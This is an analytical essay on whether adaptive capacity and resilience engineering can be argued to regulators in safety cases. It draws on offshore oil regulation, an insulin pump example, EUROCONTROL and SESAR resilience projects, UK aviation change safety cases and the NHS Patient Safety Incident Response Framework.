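# Can adaptive capacity be argued to a regulator in a safety case?

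## What is a safety case, and what is adaptive capacity?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that wants to run or sell the system writes the case, and a regulator judges it. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s and spread after a series of disasters. These included the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can be approved.

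Adaptive capacity is the ability of a system, including its people and organisation, to adjust when conditions change, whether or not anyone expected the change. A hospital ward has some adaptive capacity if it can keep patients safe on a night when a third of the staff are off sick and the computers are down. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety science, hold that much of ordinary safety comes from adjustments like these, and that procedures don't describe most of them.

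If they are right, a safety case that leaves out adaptive capacity also leaves out much of the reason the system is safe. Including it is awkward because someone has to say what the organisation will do about problems nobody has thought of yet, and a regulator has to decide whether to believe it. Aviation and healthcare have both struggled with this problem. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a severe form of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come to AI from the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that it may be difficult even to list an adequate set of threatening events for AI applications.

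### Who writes it, who judges it, and what acceptance permits

In Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, for example, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a production platform to write a safety case and submit it to the authority, which is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The operator must submit the case at least six months before start-up, unless the authority agrees to a shorter period, and may not run the platform until the authority accepts the case.

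Once the authority accepts a safety case, the operator may operate on the terms it wrote there. The operator must follow the procedures in the case wherever they relate to health, safety or the environment, and departing from them is a criminal matter. It must also review the whole case at least every five years. The operator must normally submit any material revision three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the authority accepts it. The authority can also demand revisions, suspend the case if it finds those revisions unacceptable, and prohibit operation outright.

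An operator cannot wait three months during a platform fire, and the law was evidently drafted with such emergencies in mind. An operator on trial for departing from its procedures has a defence if it can prove that following them was not in the best interests of health and safety in the circumstances, and that there was too little time to revise the case. The law therefore allows for adaptation, but as a defence after the event, with the burden of proof on the operator. This differs considerably from letting the operator argue beforehand that its people will adapt well.

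The United States regulates infusion pumps, which feed drugs or fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, more loosely. The Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends a safety case, but a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The manufacturer submits its case before the pump goes on sale, and the agency uses it to decide whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market.

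It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), who are researchers in the field, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Much of it consists of interviews with practitioners and accounts of big projects that went well. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities would be no better, because the effects are so hard to measure. Nobody has measured the value of safety cases well, and including adaptive capacity would add something else that is hard to measure.

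### An infusion pump, and the hazard nobody listed

Hawkins works through a simplified safety case for an insulin pump. The case consists of the manufacturer's claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. "The pump" means the device in the design document, "routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the manufacturer has made the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. The argument is that the manufacturer has dealt with each hazard in its hazard log, a running list of ways the pump could hurt someone. The log has three entries (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection), and each becomes a smaller claim that needs its own support. For low blood sugar, the evidence might be test results on how accurately the pump delivers the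 dose a nurse has set.

Engineers fill the log through hazard analysis, which they do early. They describe the system and its surroundings, ask what could go wrong between them, and write safety requirements to address those problems. Nearly all later work, including testing, checks the system against those requirements.

Even if the evidence for all three smaller claims is perfect, the top claim can still be false, because it covers every hazard and the argument covers only the hazards in the log. The argument also needs the premise that the log is complete. In Hawkins's example, the log is incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients have an allergic reaction to the materials, but nobody had written that down.

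Safety engineers call a reason a defeater if its truth would undermine a claim or the step from evidence to claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the claim that a valve cannot stick is rebutted by the fact that one stuck last year. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. "The hazard log may be incomplete" is an undercutting defeater, and it applies to every safety case that argues hazard by hazard.

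Hawkins's manufacturer adds allergic reactions to the log and also responds in two other ways. First, it argues that qualified people compiled the log by a rigorous process and that others reviewed it. The FDA likewise recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. This is reasonable, but it is evidence about the people who looked, and careful people miss things. Second, the manufacturer sets up a reporting system so that users can flag new hazards once the pump is in service. Here it claims that it will find out about a hazard and respond, rather than that it already knows the hazard. This is a small claim about adaptive capacity within an otherwise conventional safety case. Its predictable weakness is that, as Hawkins notes, some of the evidence for it cannot exist until the pumps are in use.

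An incomplete list of hazards can lead to accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They say the problems have been in the requirements themselves, and may go back to the hazard analysis. That is a sweeping claim, but the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX fit it, because the developers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. The British military lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had "missed the key dangers".

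The offshore rules require the operator to show that it has identified all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident, but only so far as it is reasonable to expect this when it submits the case. That seems about right as law, since no operator can be blamed for failing to list hazards it could not have known about. However, an accepted case can meet every legal requirement and still miss a hazard that could cause a major accident.

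### Resilience, and work as people do it

Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after disturbances so that required operations continue under both expected and unexpected conditions. Woltjer (2019), in *Exploring Resilience at Interconnected System Levels in Air Traffic Management*, treats adaptive capacity as the component that separates resilience from mere robustness or bouncing back. His example is a control room whose traffic display goes black. Controllers normally keep aircraft both safe and on time, but without the display they mostly give up on punctuality and use any means they have to keep aircraft apart. The system has switched to a different job that is right for the situation, rather than returning to its earlier state.

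Hollnagel breaks resilience down into four abilities, which Woltjer sets out.

- To anticipate is to know what to expect, such as a storm that will push traffic into a neighbouring sector this afternoon.
- To monitor is to know what to look for, in one's own performance as well as in the world outside.
- To respond is to know what to do when something happens, including when to drop a goal.
- To learn is to know what has happened, and to change the next response because of it.

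Woltjer connects these to things that safety departments already do, such as risk assessment, safety indicators and incident investigation. A regulator could inspect much of that today. Resilience engineers want the same departments to study ordinary successful work as well as failures.

That preference is called Safety-I, the view of safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* gives that definition for aviation. A healthcare white paper hosted by NHS England (2015) gives almost the same one and adds the presumption that things go wrong because of identifiable failures or malfunctions. Safety-II is the view of safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. The pump's hazard log is pure Safety-I because one person identifies a malfunction and another prevents it.

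The case for Safety-II rests on a gap between work-as-imagined, or work as procedures and managers describe it, and work-as-done, or work as people carry it out. One of the FDA's own examples of pump hazards shows this gap. A pump's software may limit the dose a nurse can enter, and sometimes the limit does not suit the patient's treatment, so the nurse works around it. The hazard table lists this workaround as a cause of harm, and it may well be one, especially if nurses have to do it so often that they stop reading the limits. But sometimes the workaround is also how the patient gets the right dose. Hollnagel (2017) draws a strong conclusion from such cases, that constraining people's variability to remove failures "will also remove successful everyday work".

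The word "will" is too strong. Some constraints prevent more harm than good, and a dose limit that prevents a tenfold overdose is probably one of them. But the weaker point holds, and it is still a problem for the writer of a safety case. The case describes work-as-imagined. If part of the system's safety comes from departures from that description, the case gives the wrong explanation of why the system is safe, even where its conclusion is true.

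### What "unexpected" can mean

A safety case argues from specified conditions, such as a particular pump, its users and its hazards. Adaptive capacity matters most in conditions that nobody specified, which makes it hard to support with evidence in a safety case. Drills test the response to chosen scenarios, and past incidents show only that the organisation coped with those incidents. From either kind of evidence, the regulator has to infer how the organisation would cope in conditions that no one can describe. That inference is open to an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, as broad as the one about the hazard log.

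Woltjer observes that, in traditional safety engineering, an "unexpected" condition could just be one that the safety case does not document. This makes the problem somewhat smaller, because engineers had thought of some of these conditions but left them out of the formal assessment after judging them too improbable or too mild. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. Engineers design for a stated set of worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami. The threats outside that set include some that people knew of and dismissed, and others that were truly unknown.

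The difference matters a great deal to a regulator because dismissed conditions, unlike true unknowns, can leave a record. If the developer keeps the probability and severity scores that led to a scenario being dismissed, an inspector can read them, dispute them and ask for a drill on three of the discarded scenarios. When an organisation says it is ready for the unexpected, it is therefore worth asking how much of the unexpected someone had already considered and dismissed.

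Woltjer points out that many complex air traffic situations have both expected and unexpected aspects, and that controllers handle everyday situations by combining past experience and prepared responses in new ways. He therefore doubts that a narrower definition from David Woods, another founder of the field, can be applied easily. Woods reserves "resilience" for disturbances that call the organisation's whole model of its own competence into question, and it may be very hard to tell at the time whether that has happened.

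### Two kinds of promise

Some claims about coping are much easier to argue than others. A bounded response claim is a claim that, whatever the cause, a named kind of harm will be held below a stated limit within a stated time. An open-ended adaptation claim is a claim that an organisation will cope with whatever happens, with no stated outcome, limit or time.

Suppose the manager of a block of flats tells residents that, whatever stops the lift, nobody will still be stuck inside it an hour later. This is a bounded response claim. She doesn't need to list the possible causes, and a resident can test the claim by stopping the lift on a Sunday night and timing the response. Suppose she instead tells them that the caretaker is very experienced and can handle anything that comes up in the building. This is an open-ended adaptation claim. It may be true, and residents may be right to find it reassuring,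 but no such test could refute it because she hasn't said what would count as failing to handle something.

Engineers already build on the bounded pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards, relatively simple protection systems that monitor a few external measurements and act when one leaves the safe range. A guard on a nuclear reactor can work from flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core. The pattern also doesn't require adopting Safety-II. *Work-As-Done*, Darby's (2014) review of Hollnagel's book on the subject, quotes Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I, which includes containing the effects of malfunctions and hazards as well as eliminating their causes.

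A test still can't show that the claim holds "whatever the cause". If the resident stops the lift with a switch, she learns how fast the engineer comes when one lift stops. A power cut across the city would stop hundreds of lifts at once and leave everyone calling the same few engineers, perhaps with the phones down too. So the manager still needs a hazard list, covering whatever could stop both the lift and the rescue. It is much shorter than a list of everything that could stop the lift, which helps, but it can be incomplete in the same way the pump's list was. A frontier AI developer would also have difficulty saying what corresponds to the lift, and to someone being stuck in it.

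## What did European aviation make of Safety-II?

European air traffic management spent about ten years trying to bring resilience engineering into its safety assessments. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, started the first project in January 2007, and the last of the main projects reported in June 2016. Few organisations were better placed to turn adaptive capacity into something a regulator could accept, because EUROCONTROL already knew safety cases well. Its *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) had replaced a version from 2003.

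### The 2009 white paper

EUROCONTROL published *A White Paper on Resilience Engineering for ATM* (air traffic management) in September 2009. The paper's first premise is that procedures are incomplete in all but extremely simple situations. People therefore adjust what they do to the time, information and resources they have, and because all of these are limited, the adjustments are only approximate. They usually work, but occasionally adjustments in different parts of the system combine badly, and a small variation has a very large effect. The paper's example is the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. Several weakly connected factors combined to cause it, and few people would have considered it credible beforehand.

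The leading method at the time was the Functional Resonance Assessment Method, or FRAM. An analyst lists the activities that make up a service and describes six aspects of each: input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. For an aircraft flying over a sector, EUROCONTROL listed ten activities, including monitoring, planning and giving clearances to the pilot. The analyst then assesses how much each activity can vary, looks for variations that could reinforce one another, and proposes countermeasures. FRAM was closer to older methods than its vocabulary suggests, because its countermeasures usually dampen variation and EUROCONTROL wanted analysts to calibrate their assessments from accident databases as far as possible.

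EUROCONTROL said the work was still at the "feasibility stage". A first main case study, on a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, was due that year. EUROCONTROL planned more test cases after that and aimed to have "an additional tool for safety cases" ready by 2013, when Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research), was to begin implementation. The later work can therefore fairly be judged by what it offered to someone writing a safety case.

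### The 2013 white paper

In 2013, EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* made a broader argument, which healthcare researchers adapted two years later. Traditional safety analysis divides a system into parts and classifies each part as working or failed. This suits a radar, but it suits a controller much less well because a controller's performance varies throughout the day without ever stopping completely.

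EUROCONTROL holds that air traffic management is now intractable, meaning that people understand only part of how it works, any description needs a great many details, and the system changes before anyone can finish describing it. If so, nobody can fully write down what controllers should do, even in common situations, and good results depend on controllers' adjustments.

A safety case rests on a description of the system, so this premise would cause serious trouble for one if it held without limit. EUROCONTROL did not take it that far. It conceded that most adverse events are relatively simple, or that safety staff can treat them as simple without serious consequences. It insisted that Safety-I and Safety-II are complementary, and that most existing methods can stay. It recommended some new habits to go with them:

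- Investigators should study how work usually goes right. After a runway incursion, for example, they would first ask how the same manoeuvre had succeeded many times before.
- Safety departments should choose what to learn from by how often it happens, rather than only by how bad it was.
- Everyone should stay alert to possible failure and resist the most optimistic reading of events.
- Managers should give staff time to reflect and share experience, and should treat spending on safety as spending on productivity.

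EUROCONTROL gives three reasons why regulators stay with Safety-I. Their main task has historically been to protect customers and the public from harm. They work far from the control room and have little chance to see how controllers do the job. And it is much simpler to count the few events that go wrong than the many that don't. These reasons are plausible, but there is probably a fourth. A regulator sometimes has to refuse permission and defend the refusal to a provider that has already spent a lot of money. It can do that much more easily by pointing to a failure rate above an agreed limit than by arguing that controllers don't adjust well enough, unless there is already an agreed definition of "enough".

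EUROCONTROL did not define how to argue adaptive capacity in a safety case. Suppose an air navigation provider followed all of EUROCONTROL's advice for two years and then asked to open a new approach route. The provider could show the regulator interviews, observations and a better understanding of daily work. But it would have no acceptance criterion, meaning a level of adaptive capacity below which the regulator should refuse, and no agreed measure to compare with that level. It would also have no form of argument leading from "our controllers adjust in these ways" to "the new route is acceptably safe". A safety case needs all three, though a white paper on how to think about safety need not supply them.

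### Counting what goes right

EUROCONTROL believed that Safety-II solved one measurement problem. Under Safety-I, perfect safety means no accidents and so nothing to measure, which makes it hard to show that an improvement has worked. Safety is instead measured under Safety-II by counting successes, with more successes meaning a higher level of safety, so EUROCONTROL concluded that improvement can be demonstrated.

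EUROCONTROL reports 75 accidents on 37.5 million flights in 2012, or one for every 500,000. SESAR wanted to improve safety tenfold, but a single provider might have to wait many years to tell from its accident count whether it had met that goal.

Counting successes doesn't help, though, because the count follows from the total and the number of failures. EUROCONTROL's own illustration has 1 failure in 10,000 events, so the 9,999 successes carry the same information as the 1 failure. Suppose a provider halves its true failure rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The chance of getting through the next 10,000 events without a failure rises from about 37% to about 61%. A clean record would be weak evidence of improvement, since it was fairly likely even at the old rate, and recording it as "10,000 successes" would not make it stronger.

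A count of successes is misleading without the total number of events. If traffic doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 events and failures rise from 1 to 4, successes rise from 9,999 to 19,996 even though the failure rate has doubled. This is a practical concern in aviation. According to EUROCONTROL, airport traffic in 15 EU states rose from about 4.9 million movements in 1978 to about 13.3 million in 2008, so the number of successes would have nearly tripled even if flying had become no safer.

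The count also doesn't show how much reserve remains. Two approach units could have identical records of 9,999 successes and 1 failure. In one, controllers usually have spare room between arrivals and a colleague free to help. In the other, they work at minimum separation through every peak and rely on steady winds and on pilots leaving the runway quickly. The second unit is probably much closer to trouble.

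EUROCONTROL could best reply that the evidence lies in how people achieved the successes. It wanted safety staff to study the 9,999 cases to understand them, and argued that frequent, small events are easy to monitor. A safety department could record how often controllers work at minimum separation, how often they call for help, and how many options they have left when a late arrival turns up. Those records would reveal the difference between the two units years before the accident figures did.

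This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim about counting. The provider now measures margins and workload, and has to argue that these predict harm. The records can also be hard to interpret. If controllers improvise more this year than last, they may have become more skilled, or they may be having to make up for faults in the system. EUROCONTROL itself warns that many adverse outcomes come from shortcuts that pile up, and admits that there are few ways to classify everyday success. SESAR set up a project to work out what to look for in a control room.

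### Eight principles for air traffic control

SESAR develops new technology and working methods for European air traffic. It aimed to improve safety while also tripling capacity and halving costs, and changes of that kind can use up the slack controllers depend on. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the programme, assigned project 16.01.02 to write resilience guidance for the Safety Reference Material, the method SESAR projects use to assess the safety of what they design.

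The team started with failures. As Woltjer, Haraldsson and colleagues, in *Resilience in ATM operations*, describe it, staff from air navigation providers spent two one-week workshops on 15 incidents from two European providers, asking about prevention, recovery and mitigation. The team used the answers to write principles of robustness, which it defined as the ability to anticipate and handle expected disturbances. It then turned to everyday work. Researchers observed three control towers and held interviews and workshops with controllers, managers and safety staff from other units. From this material and the research literature they drafted ten principles of resilience. Woltjer lists the eight that the project's guidance used:

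- work-as-done;
- varying conditions, both expected and unexpected;
- the signals and cues that operators interpret;
- trade-offs between goals, such as safety against runway capacity;
- adaptive capacity;
- couplings and interactions, through which a small problem can spread;
- timing, pacing and synchronisation;
- under-specification, which obliges people to make approximate adjustments.

Approach controllers may steer each arriving aircraft by giving it headings until it is close to the runway. That lets them fit in an unexpected flight, avoid a storm or make room for an emergency while keeping the runway busy. The procedures don't describe the technique in detail, so an assessor who had read only the procedures might never notice if a new tool that scheduled arrivals differently took away some of this freedom. In one incident, a controller activated a flight by hand in a way the software's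 designers hadn't expected. The problem looked solved from that controller's position, but the system had sent the flight to the previous sector instead of the next one.

Woltjer and colleagues also divide adaptive capacity into two parts, a useful distinction for anyone writing a safety case. Base adaptive capacity is what an organisation prepares in advance: training, procedures, technical capabilities, contingency plans and ways of working with degraded equipment. A regulator can already inspect most of this. The rest comes mainly from people's ability to notice problems, manage their attention and reach a goal by other means. Woltjer and colleagues don't offer a way to certify this ability, but they say it survives only if designers account for the information and conditions people need to use it.

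In the finished method, an assessor holds workshops where operational staff describe, principle by principle, how the work is done now and how it would be done after the change. The output is a qualitative description. *Towards understanding work-as-done in air traffic management safety assessment and design* (Woltjer, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the method on a concept in which aircraft aim to reach a set point at a controlled time. In the initial evaluation, the method gave projects a vocabulary for discussing resilience and a way to document it, brought the discussion closer to operational practice, and widened it to include business and environmental matters. It also let assessors describe properties that emerge from the whole system.

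These are benefits to discussion. They may well lead to safer designs, but showing this would require comparing assessments made with and without the method to see which found more of the problems that later appeared in service. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* on 16.01.02 lists "to demonstrate, definitively, the benefits" of applying resilience engineering among the remaining challenges.

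### Remote towers, aircraft spacing and three further cases

A second project, 16.06.01b, took over in spring 2014. Its team revised the guidance, trained safety assessors in it, had them apply it to SESAR designs, and fed the lessons back into the guidance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) describes two main applications and three smaller ones.

The first main application was the remote tower, where staff serve an airport from somewhere else using cameras and screens. In this design, one remote tower served two quiet airports. The team studied adaptive capacity, work-as-done and varying conditions in a full air traffic control service at Sundsvall in Sweden and a flight information service at Bodø in Norway. It identified challenges that could affect safety and some opportunities to make the design more resilient. Much of the reported gain was to the guidance,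 whose steps for preparing a study, collecting and analysing data, and identifying requirements the team improved.

The second was aircraft spacing, in which the flight crew takes on the task of keeping a set interval behind another aircraft, either by staying behind it or by merging behind it. The team explored the strategies that experienced operational staff use when conditions vary, and how the new design would affect those strategies. The team's recommendations covered the design and how to manage and operate it day to day, along with effects on capacity, the environment and cost. This is the clearest case of the method working as intended, because the team fed what it learned about how people cope back into the design while it could still be changed.

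The three smaller applications were the controlled arrival times from the earlier test, planning across several sectors, and a technique for merging arrival streams at a single point in complex airspace. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the results helped developers overcome several design problems. The final validation report for the controlled arrival times exercise included the resilience assessment.

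The project concluded that any safety practitioner with suitable training can carry out a resilience analysis, provided that experienced controllers, pilots and technicians contribute. It called the results meaningful and useful, and said that the method could make safety assessment more holistic. Five applications are decent evidence that people can use the guidance, but weak evidence that it improves safety, because the project was judging its own work and the report doesn't compare the results with what an ordinary assessment would have found. The definitive demonstration that the earlier team had asked for was still missing. The report also justifies the focus on design by saying that the underlying causes of most accidents go back to design. This sounds a lot like the search for causes that safety managers should move beyond, according to the 2013 white paper.

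### Did the guidance change an approval?

Neither final report describes a regulator granting, refusing or altering an approval because of a resilience analysis. The work produced advice to designers instead.

That is partly a matter of timing. SESAR develops concepts, and regulators decide on them later, when a national provider wants to put one into service. If a workshop at Sundsvall improved the design of a remote tower, the regulator would receive the better design but might never hear about the workshop. The guidance could therefore have made some approvals easier without any record of its influence. But that would still be different from getting a regulator to accept adaptive capacity as part of the safety argument.

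In 2016 the guidance was part of the Safety Reference Material. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expected projects to use the guidance throughout SESAR2020, the programme's next phase, and several air navigation providers to adopt it. It described the contribution to standards as indirect.

Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EUROCONTROL has since released an expanded version of the Safety Reference Material for SESAR 3 projects, services to drones, and the changes to air traffic systems that providers must assess under EU Regulation 2017/373. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, reviewed the expanded method and wrote a letter identifying its advantages. It is unclear how much of the resilience guidance the expanded version keeps. Even if it keeps all of it, EASA's letter is about the whole assessment method and is not a decision that a provider's adaptive capacity is good enough.

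Later research returned to quantification, although the 2013 white paper had criticised "quantification with illusory precision". FARO, a SESAR project whose last reporting period ended in October 2022 according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, used reports of past incidents to build a framework for safety and resilience. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, one stream of work developed safety performance functions, another covered resilience engineering and data-based quantitative methods, and a third integrated the two. The research used Bayesian belief networks, which link the probabilities of connected events.

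### What an aviation regulator looks for

In Britain, an air traffic service provider needs approval before it changes the system that delivers the service, and the regulator may review the change first. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Change management and change notification process* defines that system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. People are therefore within the scope of a change safety case, and a provider could in principle base its argument on what they can do.

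Eaton and Barker (2018), in *Regulatory perspective on the review and content of a behaviour-based safety case*, describe work to establish how a regulator should review such a case. They found that it needs certain key elements to show that the changed system's predicted behaviour will meet the necessary safety criteria. They announced guidance, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) gives the detail. It lists thirteen things of which an authority must be satisfied. The three core ones are that the provider sets criteria for acceptable safety, predicts how the changed service will perform, and shows that the prediction meets the criteria. The criteria are measurable parameters with acceptable limits, which the provider keeps monitoring after the change to check its prediction.

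The authority judges the case it receives and may challenge it using its own expertise, but it doesn't fill gaps in the argument or carry out independent verification. It can't check everything, so it concentrates on the areas of greatest risk. SMICG, an international safety management group of aviation authorities, also allows regulators to check only a sample, although it would prefer a complete evaluation.

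Resilience analysis is rather well suited to the Civil Aviation Authority's requirement that the case cover the whole scope of a change, including parts that nobody altered but whose existing evidence no longer holds because their surroundings have changed. For example, a new scheduling tool may not alter the headsets, screens or training of the controllers who steer arrivals by hand, but may still remove the conditions under which their technique worked. If workshop participants discover this, they have found a defeater for the claim that the change affects only the scheduling tool, and the regulator should welcome it.

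The two approaches disagree about whether a system can be fully described. The Civil Aviation Authority defines a specification as a declaration of *all* the behaviour of a part in its predicted environment, with evidence for each element. EUROCONTROL holds that any description of air traffic management will be incomplete. If EUROCONTROL is right, nobody can fully meet the definition for a room of controllers. In practice the requirement is somewhat flexible, because the authority also asks whether the specification is sufficient for designing a safe change, and whether the remaining uncertainties undermine the case. A provider that agreed with EUROCONTROL could say which behaviour it cannot specify and argue that the conclusion still holds. Such a safety case would be honest, but probably hard to get through review.

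The larger gap is in criteria and prediction. Suppose a workshop finds that a controller serving two airports gets through busy spells by making one aircraft wait. The provider could turn this description into a bounded response claim that, when movements at the two airports clash, the controller will take no more than thirty seconds to tell one aircraft to wait, whatever caused the clash. The thirty seconds is an invented figure, and a real one would need its own justification. The provider could test the claim in a simulator, with a failed camera in some runs and a vehicle on the runway in others. After opening, it could log every real clash and how long the controller took. The regulator would then have a limit, a prediction and a way to learn if the prediction was wrong, none of which the workshop supplies by itself.

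A provider might also be able to make a comparative claim, since the Civil Aviation Authority's method allows criteria that compare the changed system with the existing one. The provider would claim that the new tool leaves controllers at least as much time, information and choice as they have now. This is much more modest than claiming that they will cope with anything, and a single counterexample from a simulator could disprove it. The claim assumes that the present reserve of time, information and choice is large enough. The provider would also need a way to measure that reserve, and Woltjer, who had worked on the first SESAR project, still called metrics and measurements "particularly challenging" in 2019.

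The Civil Aviation Authority already requires providers to make one promise about how they will respond in the future. Before each stage of a change begins, the provider must have a plan for returning to a safe, assured state if the change proves unsuccessful for any reason. The provider must also define in advance how it will decide that the change has succeeded.

### Resilience in EASA's plans and in crew training

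EASA has adopted the word "resilient" at the highest level. Its safety plan sets the direction for 2023 to 2026 as a "safe, secure, sustainable and resilient aviation system", better able to deal with disruptive events "of any type". That is reasonable for a strategy, but in a safety case it would be an open-ended adaptation claim.

An inspector can't tell from a strategic aim of this kind what to verify when an airline trains its crews. Course records could show that pilots had been trained to handle surprise, and who had taught them. A better test would give a crew a failure in a simulator without briefing them on it, and set beforehand what counts as keeping the aircraft safe. Because the crew could fail, a pass would be some evidence that they can handle surprise. Like any drill, though, the test would cover only a failure that somebody had chosen.

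## What did the NHS adopt, and what can it show for it?

In European aviation, resilience engineering mostly ended up as advice to designers. In England, Safety-II entered national health policy, which now binds all NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulance services and mental health care. The policy changes how trusts must respond after something has gone wrong, but they still don't have to argue that their wards can cope with the unexpected.

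### From the 2015 white paper to the 2019 strategy

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) wrote the healthcare version of *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which repeats much of the argument EUROCONTROL had published two years earlier. Their criticism of hospitals was new. They called progress on patient safety "glacially slow" despite decades of attention and investment, and blamed an assumption that health services took from industry around 2000, when patient safety became a prominent concern. The assumption was that every accident has a cause somebody can find and fix, much as a doctor finds and treats the cause of a disease. Safety specialists in industry were already losing faith in it by then.

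If Safety-II makes care much safer, that should also have been easier to show in hospitals than improvements are in air traffic control, because hospitals have more failures to count. The white paper puts the failure rate for hospital patients at between a few percent and 10%, depending on how one counts. An air navigation provider might wait years for its accident count to show an improvement. A hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year and harms 5% of them has 2,500 cases to count, and if it halved that number, the improvement would be obvious.

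Hollnagel and his co-authors observed that no authority or regulator required anyone to look at what works well. NHS England and NHS Improvement, which by then led the health service together, took up the idea in a softer form than a requirement in *The NHS Patient Safety Strategy* (2019). They summed up their purpose as "maximising the things that go right and minimising the things that go wrong". Leistikow and Bal (2020), in *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple?*, read this strategy as an attempt to embed Safety-II principles in national policy, as Dutch hospital federations were also trying to do. The law firm Capsticks reported that Safety-II training would go into the national patient safety syllabus and into the system replacing the old national incident database.

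NHS England's web page *The NHS Patient Safety Strategy* refers to "the importance of also looking at why things routinely go right". The "also" is fair to the white paper, which proposed combining the two views. But this wording sets no requirement that a trust could fail to meet. An inspector can find out that a trust failed to investigate a death, whereas it is hard to say what would count as failing to maximise the things that go right.

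### How the incident framework works

The strategy's most concrete product for trusts was the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) dates its launch to March 2020. Seventeen providers tested an introductory version, and NHS England published the full framework in August 2022. It became mandatory for all trusts in autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026).

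Under the previous rules, the Serious Incident Framework, trusts had to investigate incidents that met a national threshold. *Closing investigations*, a study of that policy, describes a definition of "serious incident" almost two pages long, based mainly on outcomes such as unexpected or avoidable death or injury. According to Challinor and colleagues, an initial review took place within 72 hours, incidents over the threshold were then investigated, and trusts had sixty working days to complete a comprehensive report on serious, complex cases. The usual method was root cause analysis, which works backwards from the harm to its causes.

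NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished the serious incident category and its threshold. Each trust now publishes a policy and a plan on its website. The policy describes how the trust responds to incidents in general, including how it involves patients, families and staff, who oversees the work, and how it turns lessons into changes. The plan sets out which methods the trust will use for which kinds of incident, based on its incident record, current improvement work, resources, and the priorities of patients and other interested groups. For example, the trust might investigate a single incident whose causes nobody understands well, or review what it has already learned from many similar incidents.

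A trust must still investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care, and some other types of incident have their own reporting or review procedures. For other incidents, the trust decides how to respond. For example, a patient might fall and break a hip on a ward where the trust has already studied forty falls and is changing the flooring and the night staffing. The trust may record the fall, talk to the patient and family, and stop there. But both the trust and its integrated care board (the local NHS body that oversees it) must be satisfied that the work on falls addresses the known causes and that someone is monitoring whether it succeeds.

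The integrated care board doesn't sign off reports on individual incidents, and the trust's own leaders answer for their quality. Outsiders contribute earlier, when the trust settles its general approach. According to NHS Providers' *A new approach to patient safety incident response*, a wide group that includes patient partners and front-line staff has to develop and agree the plan. At one trust in East Sussex, the quality and safety committee approved the policy on 21 September 2023, the trust's board on 10 October and the integrated care board on 13 November, a week before it took effect (Creasey, 2023, *Patient safety incident response policy*).

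To get this approval, a trust has to show that it has a sensible way of learning from harm. This is a little like a regulator accepting a safety case, except that an offshore operator's safety case has to show that it has identified its major hazards and controlled the risks.

PSIRF mostly concerns learning, one of Hollnagel's four abilities alongside anticipating, monitoring and responding. It gives local judgment much more room, which fits Safety-II, and investigators are meant to study how the parts of a system interact instead of looking for a single cause. But the work still begins with an incident, which NHS England defines as an unintended or unexpected event that harmed a patient or could have. Suppose a third of a ward's staff are off sick, the computers fail, and the people on duty get every patient safely through the night. Unless somebody reports a near miss, PSIRF gives the trust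 no reason to find out how they did it.

### What inspectors can check

NHS England expects regulators and integrated care boards to consider how strong and effective a trust's incident response is. Healthcare Leader, a trade publication, reported in 2022 that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, would assess trusts against the framework. An inspector can check quite a lot:

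- whether the trust has published a policy and a plan, and whether the plan follows from its incident record;
- whether the people who lead and oversee investigations have the training that the national standards require;
- whether the trust involves patients, families and staff who want to take part;
- whether anyone monitors the changes that the trust makes afterwards.

Much of the reported progress is of this kind. NHS England's 2025 progress update, *NHS patient safety strategy*, reports more than 1.47 million completions of the basic safety course and over 70,000 of the course for boards and senior leaders. Course completions don't show how a ward performs when something unfamiliar happens. The training may well be good, though, and a trust that can't work out why its patients come to harm will probably also handle surprises badly.

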